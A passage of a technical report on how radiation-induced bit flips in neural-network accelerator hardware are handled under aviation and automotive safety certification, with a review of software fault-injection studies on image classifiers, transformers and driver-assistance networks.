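Suppose the runway network keeps its weights in a memory without error correction. Under DO-254, the developer writes a requirement that the memory return the value stored in it, reviews the design against that requirement and tests the hardware, including its timing at the extremes of temperature and supply voltage. This would catch design errors, such as a memory controller that confuses two addresses or reads too early when the chip is hot, but not a bit flipped by a particle during a flight, which can happen even when the design is correct.

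In principle, the safety assessment should account for bit flips in the memory. The engineers list the memory among the parts that could make the estimated runway position wrong, estimate how often its bits flip and enter that rate in the fault tree. If the total exceeds the limit, they add protection, such as an error-correcting code. The protection becomes a new hardware requirement, so under DO-254 the developer has to show that the decoder corrects the right bit and reports what it has done. The fault tree would not reveal a mistake in the decoder, because the calculation assumes that the decoder works as specified.

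To build the fault tree, the engineers also need to know how a wrong weight affects the network's output. Some bit flips might make the network miss the runway, some might make it report the runway in the wrong place, and many would probably have no noticeable effect. Each group belongs in a different place in the tree. Without evidence of how many flips fall into each group, the cautious assumption is that every flip makes the network report the runway in the wrong place.

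### Custom devices, bought-in designs and finished chips

EASA wrote AMC 20-152A jointly with the FAA to supplement DO-254 with numbered objectives. They apply to hardware at DAL A, B and C, and they depend on how the developer obtained the chip. A neural-network accelerator could fall into any of three categories:

| How the developer obtains the accelerator | Category | Main objectives |
|---|---|---|
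| Designs it, as a dedicated chip or for an FPGA | Custom device | The full DO-254 process if the device is complex |
| Buys the design and builds it into such a chip | COTS intellectual property | Assess the supplier and its data, then verify the block itself, after implementation and after integration |
| Buys a finished chip, or an FPGA with a ready-made accelerator in its silicon | COTS device | Manage the component, deal with its known errors and report its failure modes to the safety assessment |

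An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the developer configures after manufacture. Many FPGAs store this configuration in memory cells, so a particle strike can change the circuit as well as the data.

EASA lets a developer classify a custom device as simple only if tests and analyses can show that it works correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions. That would include a single multiplier but not a complete accelerator. For complex devices at DAL A and B, the developer must also write requirements for how the design behaves under abnormal conditions, including abnormal internal states. These requirements could help with hardware faults in the control logic. For example, one could require the accelerator to stop and raise an alarm if its control register holds a layer number that does not exist. They are much less useful for faults in the weights, because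 every 8-bit pattern is a legal weight.

High-performance accelerators are mostly commercial products, so the third category is likely to be the most common. EASA classes a COTS device as complex if, for example, it has multiple processing elements or does graphics processing. It accepts that verifying every configuration of such a device is impractical, that identifying all its potential failures is difficult, and that the buyer usually has no access to the design data. The buyer's tasks therefore include checking the manufacturer's list of known errors and justifying any use beyond the datasheet's limits. Graphics processors have met further objections under AMC 20-152A and under AMC 20-193, the guidance on multi-core processors.

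Under Objective COTS-6, which is the link to random faults, the applicant should identify the failure modes of the functions it uses, and any common modes, and feed them into the system safety assessment. EASA does not set a failure rate, diagnostic coverage or method for this objective. For an accelerator, an engineer could quickly list three failure modes: no output, late output and wrong output. The third is too broad for the fault tree because it includes both a harmless change in a score and a runway reported in the wrong place.

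Another objective, COTS-8, requires developers at DAL A and B to provide a remedy in case something inadvertently alters a critical configuration setting, meaning one the hardware needs to do its job. An example is the register that holds an accelerator's right-shift setting, where an error affects a whole layer. The weights probably fall outside the definition, because they determine what the network does rather than how the chip operates. An error in a single weight does less damage than one in that register, but there are far more weights that a fault could hit.

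### Atmospheric radiation

Like the FAA's circular, AMC 20-152A does not cover single-event effects, the faults and damage that a single particle can cause in a chip. Besides single-event upsets, these include multiple-bit upsets, in which one particle flips several bits; functional interrupts, in which a disturbed control circuit stops the chip until it is reset; and latch-ups, in which the particle triggers a short circuit that can destroy the chip.

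EASA usually deals with these effects through a certification review item, a document in which it settles a particular issue with one applicant. Its general guidance is in a certification memorandum, CM-AS-004, issued in January 2018. EASA's safety bulletin *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021) refers manufacturers to the memorandum and recommends, but does not require, that they ensure any effects on the aircraft are acceptable. EASA also warns in the bulletin that crews may not notice such an effect. If they do report a malfunction, the test on the ground may not reproduce it, and the entry in the technical log is then "no fault found".

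This case-by-case approach is older than the memorandum. According to *Single event effect general risk to avionics*, a record kept by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), EASA said in May 2010 that it had asked applicants in recent certifications, including those of the Airbus A380 and A350, to consider single- and multiple-bit upsets. The ATSB noted that this was still not a formal requirement.

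The technical basis is IEC 62396, a series of documents from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 1, *Process management for avionics* (IEC, 2016), describes the radiation at altitudes up to 60,000 feet, its effects on electronics and ways to design for them. Part 3 (IEC, 2013) covers how to design whole systems so that they still meet their development assurance levels. SAE International's *Development of Atmospheric Neutron Single Event Effects Analysis* (2018) gives engineers a worked example for the safety assessment.

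In 2016, Mutuel described two ways to decide which systems need such an analysis. EASA's memorandum, then in an earlier version, selected systems that could cause or contribute to catastrophic or hazardous failure conditions. The IEC used the DAL instead and expected more rigour at levels A and B. Mutuel preferred EASA's criterion because a DAL C item can be one of several whose combined failure is catastrophic, and a rule based on DAL might exclude it.

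The guidance now in preparation limits neural networks to DAL C and below, where the worst failure condition is normally major. Under either criterion, a network that contributes to nothing worse might receive no radiation analysis. The limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour still applies to it, but its developers could appear to meet that limit by leaving particle strikes out of the calculation.

Where an analysis is necessary, Mutuel proposes comparing the rate of failures from particle strikes with the equipment's failure rate from other random causes. If the particle-strike rate is less than a tenth of the other rate, engineers can neglect it. Otherwise they check it against the safety objective and change the design if needed. The analysis assumes normal radiation levels. Large solar flares can raise the particle flux for hours, and operators deal with them by routing flights away from high latitudes.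 At normal levels, one particle affects only one unit, so the fault tree can treat upsets in separate units as independent.

### Upsets in 100 million weights

For a first estimate, engineers multiply three numbers:

upset rate = particle flux × cross-section per bit × number of bits

The flux is the number of neutrons that pass through one square centimetre in an hour. The cross-section expresses a bit's sensitivity as an area, as if every neutron that hit this area flipped the bit and no others did. A network with 100 million 8-bit weights has 800 million weight bits. With an illustrative cross-section of 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per bit, their combined cross-section is 8 × 10⁻⁷ cm².

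| | Sea level | Cruise altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per cm² per hour | 13 | 6,000 |
| Upsets per hour | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Raw upset rate in FIT | 10,400 | 4,800,000 |
| Average time between upsets | 96,000 hours | 208 hours |

A car driven 300 hours a year would have one such upset in about 320 years, and a fleet of a million such cars would have about 3,100 a year. An aircraft that loads its weights before each ten-hour flight would have an upset on about one flight in 21. The wrong weight would stay in use for five hours on average, unless the system reloaded or corrected it earlier.

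Mutuel gives both flux values, the lower for New York City and the higher for 40,000 feet at a latitude of 45 degrees. The higher value is rounded up as a precaution and is about twice what NASA measured in flight in 1997. Halving the flux doubles the average time between upsets to 417 hours. Both values count only neutrons above 10 million electronvolts. EASA points out that much slower neutrons can also flip bits, for instance by reacting with the boron in many chips, so the calculation leaves out some upsets.

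The cross-section is much less certain because it differs widely between memory technologies. Mutuel recommends using the manufacturer's data wherever possible but says that manufacturers publish very little. The 10⁻¹⁵ cm² is a round number for illustration and does not describe any particular memory. A memory with a tenth of this cross-section would have one upset every 2,080 hours at cruise altitude.

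Some sources express sensitivity in FIT per megabit at sea level. A cross-section of 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per bit corresponds to 13 FIT per megabit, so 800 megabits give the same 10,400 FIT. Mutuel prints the conversion factor the wrong way round. A sensitivity of 1 FIT per megabit corresponds to a cross-section of roughly 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ cm² per bit.

If every upset at cruise altitude led to a failure condition, the rate would exceed even the reference value for minor failure conditions. To stay within the limits, no more than one upset in 480 may cause a major failure condition, and no more than one in 48,000 may cause a hazardous one. At these fractions, upsets alone would reach the limits, with no allowance for failures in the rest of the hardware.

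According to Mutuel, engineers can justify a lower rate in several ways. One is to count only the bits in the parts of the chip in use, but this hardly helps with a neural network, because nearly all its weights take part in every inference. Another is to apply a general reduction, based on the observation that it takes 10 to 100 upsets to produce one functional failure. Mutuel recommends a factor of 10 where no better data exist. That would leave 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. Even a factor of 100 would leave 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, almost five times the limit for a major failure condition. The observation also doesn't come from neural networks, which may mask more or fewer upsets than ordinary electronics.

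The remaining option is to inject errors and count how many cause a functional failure. Mutuel writes that fault injection is cheaper than radiation testing, but that its quality depends on how well it reaches all the critical points in a circuit. For the most critical systems, at DAL A, Mutuel prefers tests to calculations from datasheets.

Protection reduces the rate much more predictably. Suppose an error-correcting code can repair one wrong bit in each 64-bit word, which holds eight weights. Two particles hitting the same word could defeat it, but the chance of that happening anywhere in the memory during a ten-hour flight is about one in ten billion. A single particle that flips two bits in one word is a more likely cause of failure. If one upset in 1,000 did this, such errors would occur at 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the limit for a major failure condition but well above the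 limit for a hazardous one. Many codes can detect two wrong bits but not repair them, so the system could reload the weights instead of using the corrupted ones.

### ED-324/ARP6983

SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. Its main project is ED-324/ARP6983, a development standard for systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft. The first edition will cover only networks that are trained on labelled examples before deployment and do not learn in operation. It will also cover only functions up to DAL C, so developers cannot use it for functions that the hazard assessment assigns to DAL A or B.

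The draft's main unit is the machine learning constituent, which is one or more trained models together with the data processing they need. It can consist of hardware, software or both. Graphics processors, memory devices and other supporting hardware are "treated as random hardware". This is not an established term, but it most likely means that their failures enter the safety assessment as random failures, as they do for any other equipment. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that DO-254 still applies unchanged to the hardware, so the term cannot mean an exemption from design assurance. The three work for the helicopter makers Leonardo and Airbus Helicopters and the avionics company Collins Aerospace.

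In the same presentation, the committee classes a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A bit flip in a stored weight fits this scheme poorly, because the model was correct when the developer qualified it and the file on the ground is still correct, but the copy in the aircraft's memory has changed. As with ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 in cars, neither the "random hardware" nor the "correct software" category makes anyone responsible for connecting the memory's fault rate with the effect on the network.

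One step in the draft process comes close to connecting them. Before developers hand a model over to the ordinary hardware and software processes, they must make sure that it will perform on the aircraft's equipment as it did after training. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that developers can verify this only on the integrated system, not on each hardware or software item separately. The test is meant to find differences between the training computers and the avionics, such as differences in rounding, and it assumes healthy hardware. But a developer who has a set of images, a performance threshold and a working installation could repeat the test with injected faults.

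In August 2025, the committee was still dealing with about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying use cases are due in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there was no agreement even on initial guidance for levels A and B.

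### EASA's guidance on artificial intelligence

EASA has been preparing its own rules through a series of concept papers. It can refer to these non-binding papers when it agrees the terms of a project with an applicant. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It has separate chapters on safety assessment and on learning assurance, meaning the measures that give confidence in a trained model. Evidence about particle strikes would belong in the safety assessment, because EASA's definition of learning assurance refers to errors in "a data-driven learning process" and a particle strike is not such an error.

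According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only machine learning constituents without any items at DAL A or B. It also requires the computing platform in service to remain consistent with the one the developer validated. If the platform changes, the earlier approval does not automatically carry over, and the developer must analyse which objectives to reassess. This matters for any claim that a network tolerates hardware faults, because moving to an accelerator with a different number format or memory layout would change which faults can occur and what effects they have, even if the weights stayed the same.

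EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The main additions it announced are further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announced additions do not include hardware faults, but the new level of automation affects how engineers should treat them. Mutuel recommends determining upset rates more rigorously when the crew is not part of the operation, because nobody is there to notice a strange output and ignore it.

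EASA began the formal rulemaking with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment of 10 November 2025 that proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as its focus areas and reports that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

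In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) summarised the whole framework under four themes: AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. Hardware faults are not a separate theme. The description of AI assurance mentions robustness testing and "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment", and this link is the obvious place to cover hardware faults. A developer of neural-network hardware therefore has the same methods as any other avionics developer, including the certification memorandum on single-event effects.

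### The FAA's position

The FAA prefers to start from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it says that AI should fit into the existing aviation safety framework, with new methods only where the existing ones are clearly insufficient. It will begin with AI that has finished learning rather than AI that continues to learn in operation. It uses issue papers, the American counterpart of EASA's certification review items, to agree on new kinds of evidence.

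Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA approved an issue paper setting out how Collins could show compliance. Collins and the FAA chose a low-criticality function, DAL D. The hardware objectives of AMC 20-152A apply only at DAL C and above, so this example gives little indication of what the FAA would expect for the hardware of a more critical network.

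In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence: the model's precision, its behaviour, its expected error, the level of confidence in its output, its sensitivity and the completeness of its data. Sensitivity comes closest to covering hardware faults, but the FAA defines it as the change in the output when the input changes slightly. A bit flip in a weight changes the model, not the input, so a network that copes well with noisy images may still react badly to a large change in one of its weights.

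The FAA has also criticised ED-324 for concentrating on the development process rather than the deployed system. Fault injection on the finished equipment tests the deployed system directly, so its results seem to be the kind of evidence the FAA prefers, but the FAA has not listed them among the evidence it expects.

### Hardware targets in cars and aircraft

The two sectors differ mainly in the level at which they set numerical targets. ISO 26262 sets targets for the hardware that serves a safety goal, but DO-254 sets none, and a developer can satisfy it without calculating a failure rate. In aviation, the limits apply to failure conditions of the system or aircraft, and the applicant decides how much of each limit to allot to a particular chip.

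| | Road vehicles | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on dangerous random failures | PMHF below 10 FIT at ASIL D | From 1 FIT (catastrophic) to 10,000 FIT (major) |
| What the limit covers | All hardware that serves one safety goal | All random failures that lead to one failure condition |
| Required share of faults under control | SPFM of at least 99% at ASIL D | None |
| Undetected first faults | LFM of at least 90% at ASIL D | Counted in the fault tree over the time they may remain undetected |
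| Single faults | Allowed within the targets | May never cause a catastrophe |

The limits of 10 FIT for cars and 1 FIT for aircraft apply to different events. An ASIL D malfunction may kill one or several people, while a catastrophic failure condition usually means the loss of the aircraft.

In a car at sea level, the weight memory from the calculation above would have to go from 10,400 FIT to below 10 FIT to meet the ASIL D target, so only about one upset in 1,040 could be dangerous. For an aircraft at cruise altitude and a major failure condition, the figure was one in 480. Major is the highest level that the current drafts permit for machine learning in aviation, so a function at that level needs about half as much reduction as the most critical function in a car. A hazardous failure condition in the air would require about 46 times as much reduction as that car function.

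Aircraft developers have more freedom because they don't have to meet an SPFM target. A small chip with a very low raw fault rate may need no safety mechanism at all, as long as no single fault can cause a catastrophe. Having no percentage target also means that a large, well-protected memory cannot make up for a poorly protected controller by raising the chip's overall percentage. But the applicant has to derive the chip's target from the fault tree and persuade the authority that both the derivation and the evidence are sound, whereas a car developer can start from a published table.

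The difference also affects how engineers should report the results of fault injection. For ISO 26262, they have to decide whether each fault could violate the safety goal. For an aircraft, they have to assign each harmful fault to a failure condition, because the limit for reporting a runway in the wrong place may be a hundred times stricter than the limit for failing to report one. A study that gives only the drop in a network's accuracy would not let them do either.

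## Fault injection in software

The easiest way to find out how a hardware fault affects a network's output is to simulate the fault in software. Researchers run the trained network on an ordinary computer, change one of its numbers as a fault might, and check whether the output stays the same. They don't need the accelerator chip or its design files, so they can start before the chip exists.

### One injection, step by step

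Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a campaign that first appeared in 2019. It covered two networks: a small one of the LeNet type, which reads handwritten digits, and the compact "tiny" version of YOLO, which finds and labels objects in photographs. The faults were permanent ones in the weights, and the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the network without faults on a set of images and store its answers, the "golden" prediction.
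2. Draw up a list of faults. Each entry names a layer, a weight in that layer, one of the weight's 32 bits, and the value (0 or 1) at which the bit is stuck.
3. Apply the first fault and run all the images again.
4. Compare each answer with the golden one and log any difference.
5. Remove the fault and go on to the next one.

A fault is masked if the output is identical to that of the fault-free run. It is "safe" if the network's confidence in its top answer moves by less than 5%, and "unsafe" if the confidence moves further or the top answer changes. For YOLO, a fault is also unsafe if the network finds a different number of objects, labels them differently, or shifts the box around the top-ranked object by more than 5%. Comparing the output with the fault-free run, rather than with what the image really shows, separates the effect of the fault from errors the network makes anyway.

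To simulate a transient fault in a weight, the researcher flips the bit instead of fixing its value. Activations are harder to corrupt because they differ from image to image and exist only while the network runs. To corrupt the output of the fourth layer, the tool runs the first four layers, flips a bit in the result and passes the corrupted result to the fifth. TensorFI does this for networks written in Google's TensorFlow library, and PyTorchFI does it for those written in PyTorch. TensorFI originally handled only networks whose layers form a single chain. In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (2022), Laskar, Rahman and colleagues extended it to networks whose layers branch and rejoin, as they do in most modern networks.

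### How many faults to inject

Tiny YOLO has about 8.8 million weights. With 32 bits each and two stuck values per bit, that makes 565 million possible faults. At 0.2 seconds per image, testing all of them on just seven images would take about 25 years, so researchers inject a random sample. The usual formula for its size comes from a 2009 paper by Leveugle and colleagues:

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

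N is the number of possible faults and e is the margin of error. The value of t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. The share of faults expected to do harm is p. Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point,

t² × p × (1 − p) / e² = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0001 = 9,604

and n approaches this number as N grows. The first layer of tiny YOLO, with 27,648 possible faults, needs 7,128 injections. The largest layer has 302 million possible faults and needs 9,604, and a layer ten times that size would need no more. Ruospo and colleagues sampled each layer separately, which comes to 37,684 injections for LeNet and 112,358 for YOLO. On their server, the YOLO campaign would take about 44 hours if the images ran one after another.

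A margin of one percentage point is wide for safety purposes. In the earlier example of a car's weight memory, only one upset in 1,040 (just under 0.1%) could be dangerous. If 10 of 9,604 injected faults were harmful, the best estimate would be 0.10%, but the true share could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.19%. The margin also covers only the error from sampling faults. The campaign used 37 images for LeNet and seven for YOLO, and injecting more faults with those images would not show how the same faults affect the networks' output on other images.

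Random sampling wastes many injections on flips that could hardly matter, partly because the effect of a flip depends on the value it hits. Flipping the top exponent bit made the weight of 0.5 enormous, but the same flip turns 0 into only 2, and 3 into a number that is practically zero. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts each layer's values into ranges within which a flip has a similar numerical effect. It directs most injections to ranges that are common and whose effect is hard to predict, and weights each range in the final estimate by how often it occurs.

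They checked the method on ResNet8, a small image classifier. For this network they could also try every activation fault in their test set, about 9.4 million injections. Their sample of 34,934 injections took 28 minutes and reproduced the failure rates with average errors within the target of one percentage point. An earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours.

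BinFI, another tool, relies on the rule that larger numerical errors usually do more harm. It uses a binary search to find the bit position at which flips begin to do harm, and according to Li and colleagues it identifies 99.56% of the critical bits. This helps in deciding what to protect, but estimating a failure rate still requires a representative sample.

### Bit position, number format and masking

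Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) ran one of the first large fault-injection campaigns on neural networks, reported in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. They tested four image classifiers with five to twelve layers (ConvNet, AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN) in six number formats. They simulated single-event upsets in an accelerator's latches and buffers, with one fault per run and 3,000 injections per latch. They had no detailed hardware design, so they modified a software simulator and matched each line of its code to a hardware component. Their main criterion for a silent data corruption was a change in the top-ranked class.

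The number format affected the results more than the choice of network did. In AlexNet, 7.19% of the faults changed the top answer when the chip used a 32-bit fixed-point format with 21 integer bits. With 5 integer bits, the share was 240 times lower, about 0.03%, and with 32-bit floating point it was 0.38%. Correct values in these networks cluster around zero, so the main effect of using a format that can hold very large numbers is that a bit flip can produce one. In floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the answer, and flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. In fixed-point formats, only flips in the integer bits affected the answer.

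In AlexNet with 16-bit floating point, pooling and ReLU masked about 84% of the faults before they reached the last layer. Pooling shrinks a grid of activations by keeping only the largest value in each small area, so an error in any other value vanishes unless it makes that value the largest. ReLU removes errors that leave a value negative. Neither removes an error that makes a value hugely positive. Only about 5.5% of the errors that reached the last layer changed the ranking of the answers.

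The effect of a fault's position in the network is less clear. Li and colleagues found that faults in the first two layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet caused few corruptions, because these layers end in a normalisation step that scales each value by its neighbours and so dampens large errors. The fully connected layers at the end, in which every input is connected to every output, were the most vulnerable. Ruospo and colleagues found the opposite in LeNet, where the share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones.

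The two results may both be right, because the faults were different. An upset in a multiplier's latch corrupts one multiplication, whereas a stuck bit in a convolutional weight affects the output at every position in the image. One of LeNet's fully connected layers also has 3.2 million weights, so each contributes little. In YOLO, only the first layer stood out. The results also depended on the image. One photograph of several horses produced far more unsafe results than the others, and in one case the faulty network detected a single sheep.

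All the unsafe faults in both of these networks were in exponent bits. Exactly half of the faults on the list could have no effect, because the list included both "stuck at 0" and "stuck at 1" for every bit, and one of them always matches the stored value. The percentage of unsafe faults in such a campaign is therefore about half that in a campaign that flips bits in the same network.

### FIT estimates for Eyeriss

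From these probabilities, Li and colleagues estimated failure rates by adding up the contributions of the components:

FIT = Σ (raw rate per megabit × size in megabits × probability that an upset changes the top answer)

The study used a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, extrapolated from measurements on an older manufacturing process. The latches in the arithmetic units contributed between 0.002 and 2.45 FIT, depending on the network and the number format. That is within the study's limit of 10 FIT for the whole chip, although the accelerator is only one part of the chip.

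The buffers were a bigger problem, because the accelerator may read the same wrong value from them many times. To study them, the researchers chose Eyeriss, whose design is public, and scaled it up to what a newer process could fit on a chip. The scaled design had 1,344 processing elements with about 4 kilobytes of storage each, plus a shared buffer of 784 kilobytes, for a total of about 49 megabits. Upsets in that much storage would occur at roughly 1,000 FIT before masking. If more than 1% of them changed the answer, the buffers alone would exceed 10 FIT. The study concluded that some of the buffers could raise the accelerator's failure rate more than a hundredfold, and that without protection Eyeriss could miss the target by orders of magnitude.

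The conclusion that large buffers need protection is sound, since it follows mostly from their size. The individual FIT values are much less certain because they depend on an extrapolated raw rate and an enlarged design that nobody has built. They also apply to old classifiers.

### Hardware faults and the network's own errors

Every network makes mistakes on healthy hardware, much more often than a particle flips a bit. To assess whether rare hardware faults still deserve attention, Laskar and colleagues examined how serious the mistakes are. They tested 30 image classifiers, flipping one random bit in the output of one layer per run. They injected 3,000 faults on images that the network normally classified correctly and 3,000 on images that it normally misclassified.

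One study divided image classes by how a self-driving car would react to them. In its scheme, mistaking a bus for a cab is harmless because the car brakes for both, but mistaking a bus for an albatross is safety-critical. Mistaking a flower for a boy does not count as critical, although needless braking can also cause an accident.

For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an average of 26% of the changes that hardware faults caused were safety-critical, 4.1 times the share among the networks' own errors. For CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the average was 37%, or 2.3 times the corresponding share. The paper's summary describes this as an "up to 4 times higher probability" of a significant impact on safety.

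Both shares are conditional on something having already gone wrong. The first is the probability that a mistake is critical, given that a fault has changed the network's answer. The second is the same probability, given that the network has misclassified an image on healthy hardware. Neither includes how often faults occur or how often the network masks them. For ResNet50, one of the ImageNet networks, the missing step looks like this if the average shares apply to it:

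| | Healthy hardware | One bit flip in every image |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong, or that the fault changes | 25.2% | 1.67% |
| Share of these that are safety-critical | about 6% | 26% |
| Safety-critical errors per 100 images | about 1.6 | about 0.4 |

Even if a particle flipped a bit during every image, the network's own errors would cause about four times as many critical mistakes as the faults. With realistic fault rates, the difference would be much larger. The study does show that a mistake caused by a fault is more likely to be absurd, such as a man labelled as a mushroom. A safety case cannot use the ratio of 4.1 to compare risks. The experiment also left out changed weights, whose effects last beyond a single image.

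### Vision transformers

The networks in these studies were mostly convolutional. Newer vision systems often use transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute each patch's representation from all the others or, in some designs, from those nearby. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, tested two transformers, ViT and Swin. They consider single-bit flips often unrealistic because one fault in a large accelerator tends to corrupt many activations, so they multiplied a whole row or block of activations by an error factor. They used 100 random faults at three points in each network. For every fault, they ran all the ImageNet validation images that the network normally classifies correctly. This took about two hours per fault and more than 1,200 hours in total.

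On average, a fault changed the answer in 4.47% of cases for ViT and 2.70% for Swin. The rate varied widely with the network's confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities of its first and second choices. When the gap was below 0.01, more than half of the faults changed the answer in each network. When it was about 0.9, 1.53% did so for ViT and 0.60% for Swin.

Most ImageNet pictures are easy for these networks, so testing on a random selection gives an optimistic estimate of their resilience to faults. On the road, low-confidence images might show a pedestrian at dusk or someone half hidden by a van. A fault-injection campaign on clear daytime photographs would provide little evidence of how a fault affects the network in such scenes.

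*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) ranks the same two designs in the opposite order. It flipped random bits in the weights, and accuracy fell more abruptly for Swin than for ViT. Both rankings may be correct, because this campaign corrupted weights and the other corrupted activations. Calling one design more robust therefore makes little sense without saying where the faults occur. The 2025 study also found larger models more vulnerable and suggested that errors spread further in them. Part of the reason may simply be that a model with more weights suffers more flips at the same error rate per bit.

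The weight study is also limited because it excluded the top exponent bit from injection to avoid infinite and undefined values. Bires and colleagues found that this bit caused the most failures in ResNet8, so leaving it out removes the worst cases. *GoldenTransformer* (2025), an injection tool for transformers, has a similar weakness. Its setting for bit flips in weights applies to the fraction bits, and according to the older studies, flips in those bits hardly ever change an answer. The tool can, however, corrupt parts that only transformers have, such as the mask that controls which patches influence each other.

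The older findings on bits still hold for 32-bit floating-point networks, as does the finding that networks mask most faults. Li and colleagues later compiled figures for driving networks and several other designs. The probability that a fault reaches the output ranged from about 0.1% to 1.6%, although the figures come from different fault models. For the 8-bit integer networks, it ranged from 0.15% to 0.8%.

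Findings about which layers are most vulnerable do not generalize across networks. In ResNet8, the first three layers were among the most failure-prone, whereas the 2017 study found the last layers of its networks most vulnerable. Ruospo and colleagues warn that every network needs its own analysis and that even updating the weights could change the result. The tiny YOLO campaign, which used seven images, is a weak basis for conclusions about a current object detector.

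### Faults while a simulated car drives

A fault that changes a network's output may not cause an accident. An error on one frame may have no effect on the car because the output for the next frame is correct, or a small error in the predicted path may grow because each steering command affects what the camera sees next. To measure these effects, some researchers connect the network to a driving simulator and inject faults while the simulated car is moving.

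*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Its network, Supercombo, uses camera images and other sensor data to predict a path, lane positions and the position of the car ahead. In the CARLA simulator, the car drove at 35 miles per hour behind another vehicle in four situations, such as a curve or a car cutting in. Each run lasted up to 60 seconds.

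The researchers flipped two bits in the weights at a time. Because there are more than 53 billion such pairs, they searched for dangerous ones among the 100 weights with the greatest influence on the accuracy of the predicted path. They tested individual bit flips in these weights on recorded drives and kept the one that pushed the path furthest in a chosen direction, such as to the left. Then they repeated the search for the second bit. They also chose when to inject the faults, for example when the car was already close to the vehicle ahead and approaching it. The main campaign consisted of 400 runs.

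| Bits flipped | Moment | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two random sign bits | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two sign bits in the 20 most influential weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Two bits found by the search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Two bits found by the search | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

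The choice of bits to flip mattered much more than their timing. Faults that steered the car to the right led to a hazard after 1.32 seconds on average, so a safety mechanism for such faults would have to act within that time. In a newer version of OpenPilot with 16-bit weights, bit flips chosen by search still caused forward collisions in 27.5% of the runs.

The campaign proves that two wrong bits can make this system crash in the simulator. It does not show how likely that is, because the search selected the most harmful bits, while a particle flips bits regardless of the harm they cause. The reassuring results from the random flips do not establish the likelihood either, because the researchers flipped only sign bits in those runs. The search could also use exponent bits, which cause most of the damage in other studies. Even 400 runs with properly random flips and no collision would be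 compatible with a collision rate of up to about 0.75%.

The researchers chose double flips because common error-correcting codes cannot repair them, although such codes would still detect two wrong bits in one memory word. The search as described may also pick bits in two different words, and the code would then repair both.

Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, compared faults in different parts of a driving system. The system ran on a small Nvidia computer of the kind used in robots and vehicles, while a separate machine simulated the road. They injected one, three or five bit flips into the registers of the computer's processors during perception, planning or control, and measured how often the car completed its task. Flips during perception generally did the least harm and flips during control the most, because no later step can correct a wrong control command. Perception and planning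 used neural networks, but control, the most sensitive step, used a conventional controller.

They also tested PilotNet, a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, but only with missing camera frames and not with bit flips. With one frame in ten missing, it still completed 90% of the lane-following runs and 85% of those with a sharp curve. This result is evidence about a sensor fault, not about a faulty accelerator.

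The missing-frame results show why loss of perception accuracy is a poor substitute for a measure of driving. With one frame in ten missing, the system with separate perception and planning completed 94% of its runs when following a car, but only 55% when overtaking. The loss of perception accuracy would not reveal this difference. A fault that gives the wrong position for a parked car far from the road lowers accuracy without affecting the drive.

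Collisions and lane departures are much closer to what ISO 26262 means by violating a safety goal. However, when success is defined as completing the task, a run with a near miss can count as a success, while the same run would count as a hazard in the OpenPilot study. OpenPilot requires a supervising driver, but the simulated runs do not seem to include one who takes over. The results also depend on the braking and steering software around the network, so a developer who changes that software would have to repeat the campaign.

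### What software injection leaves out

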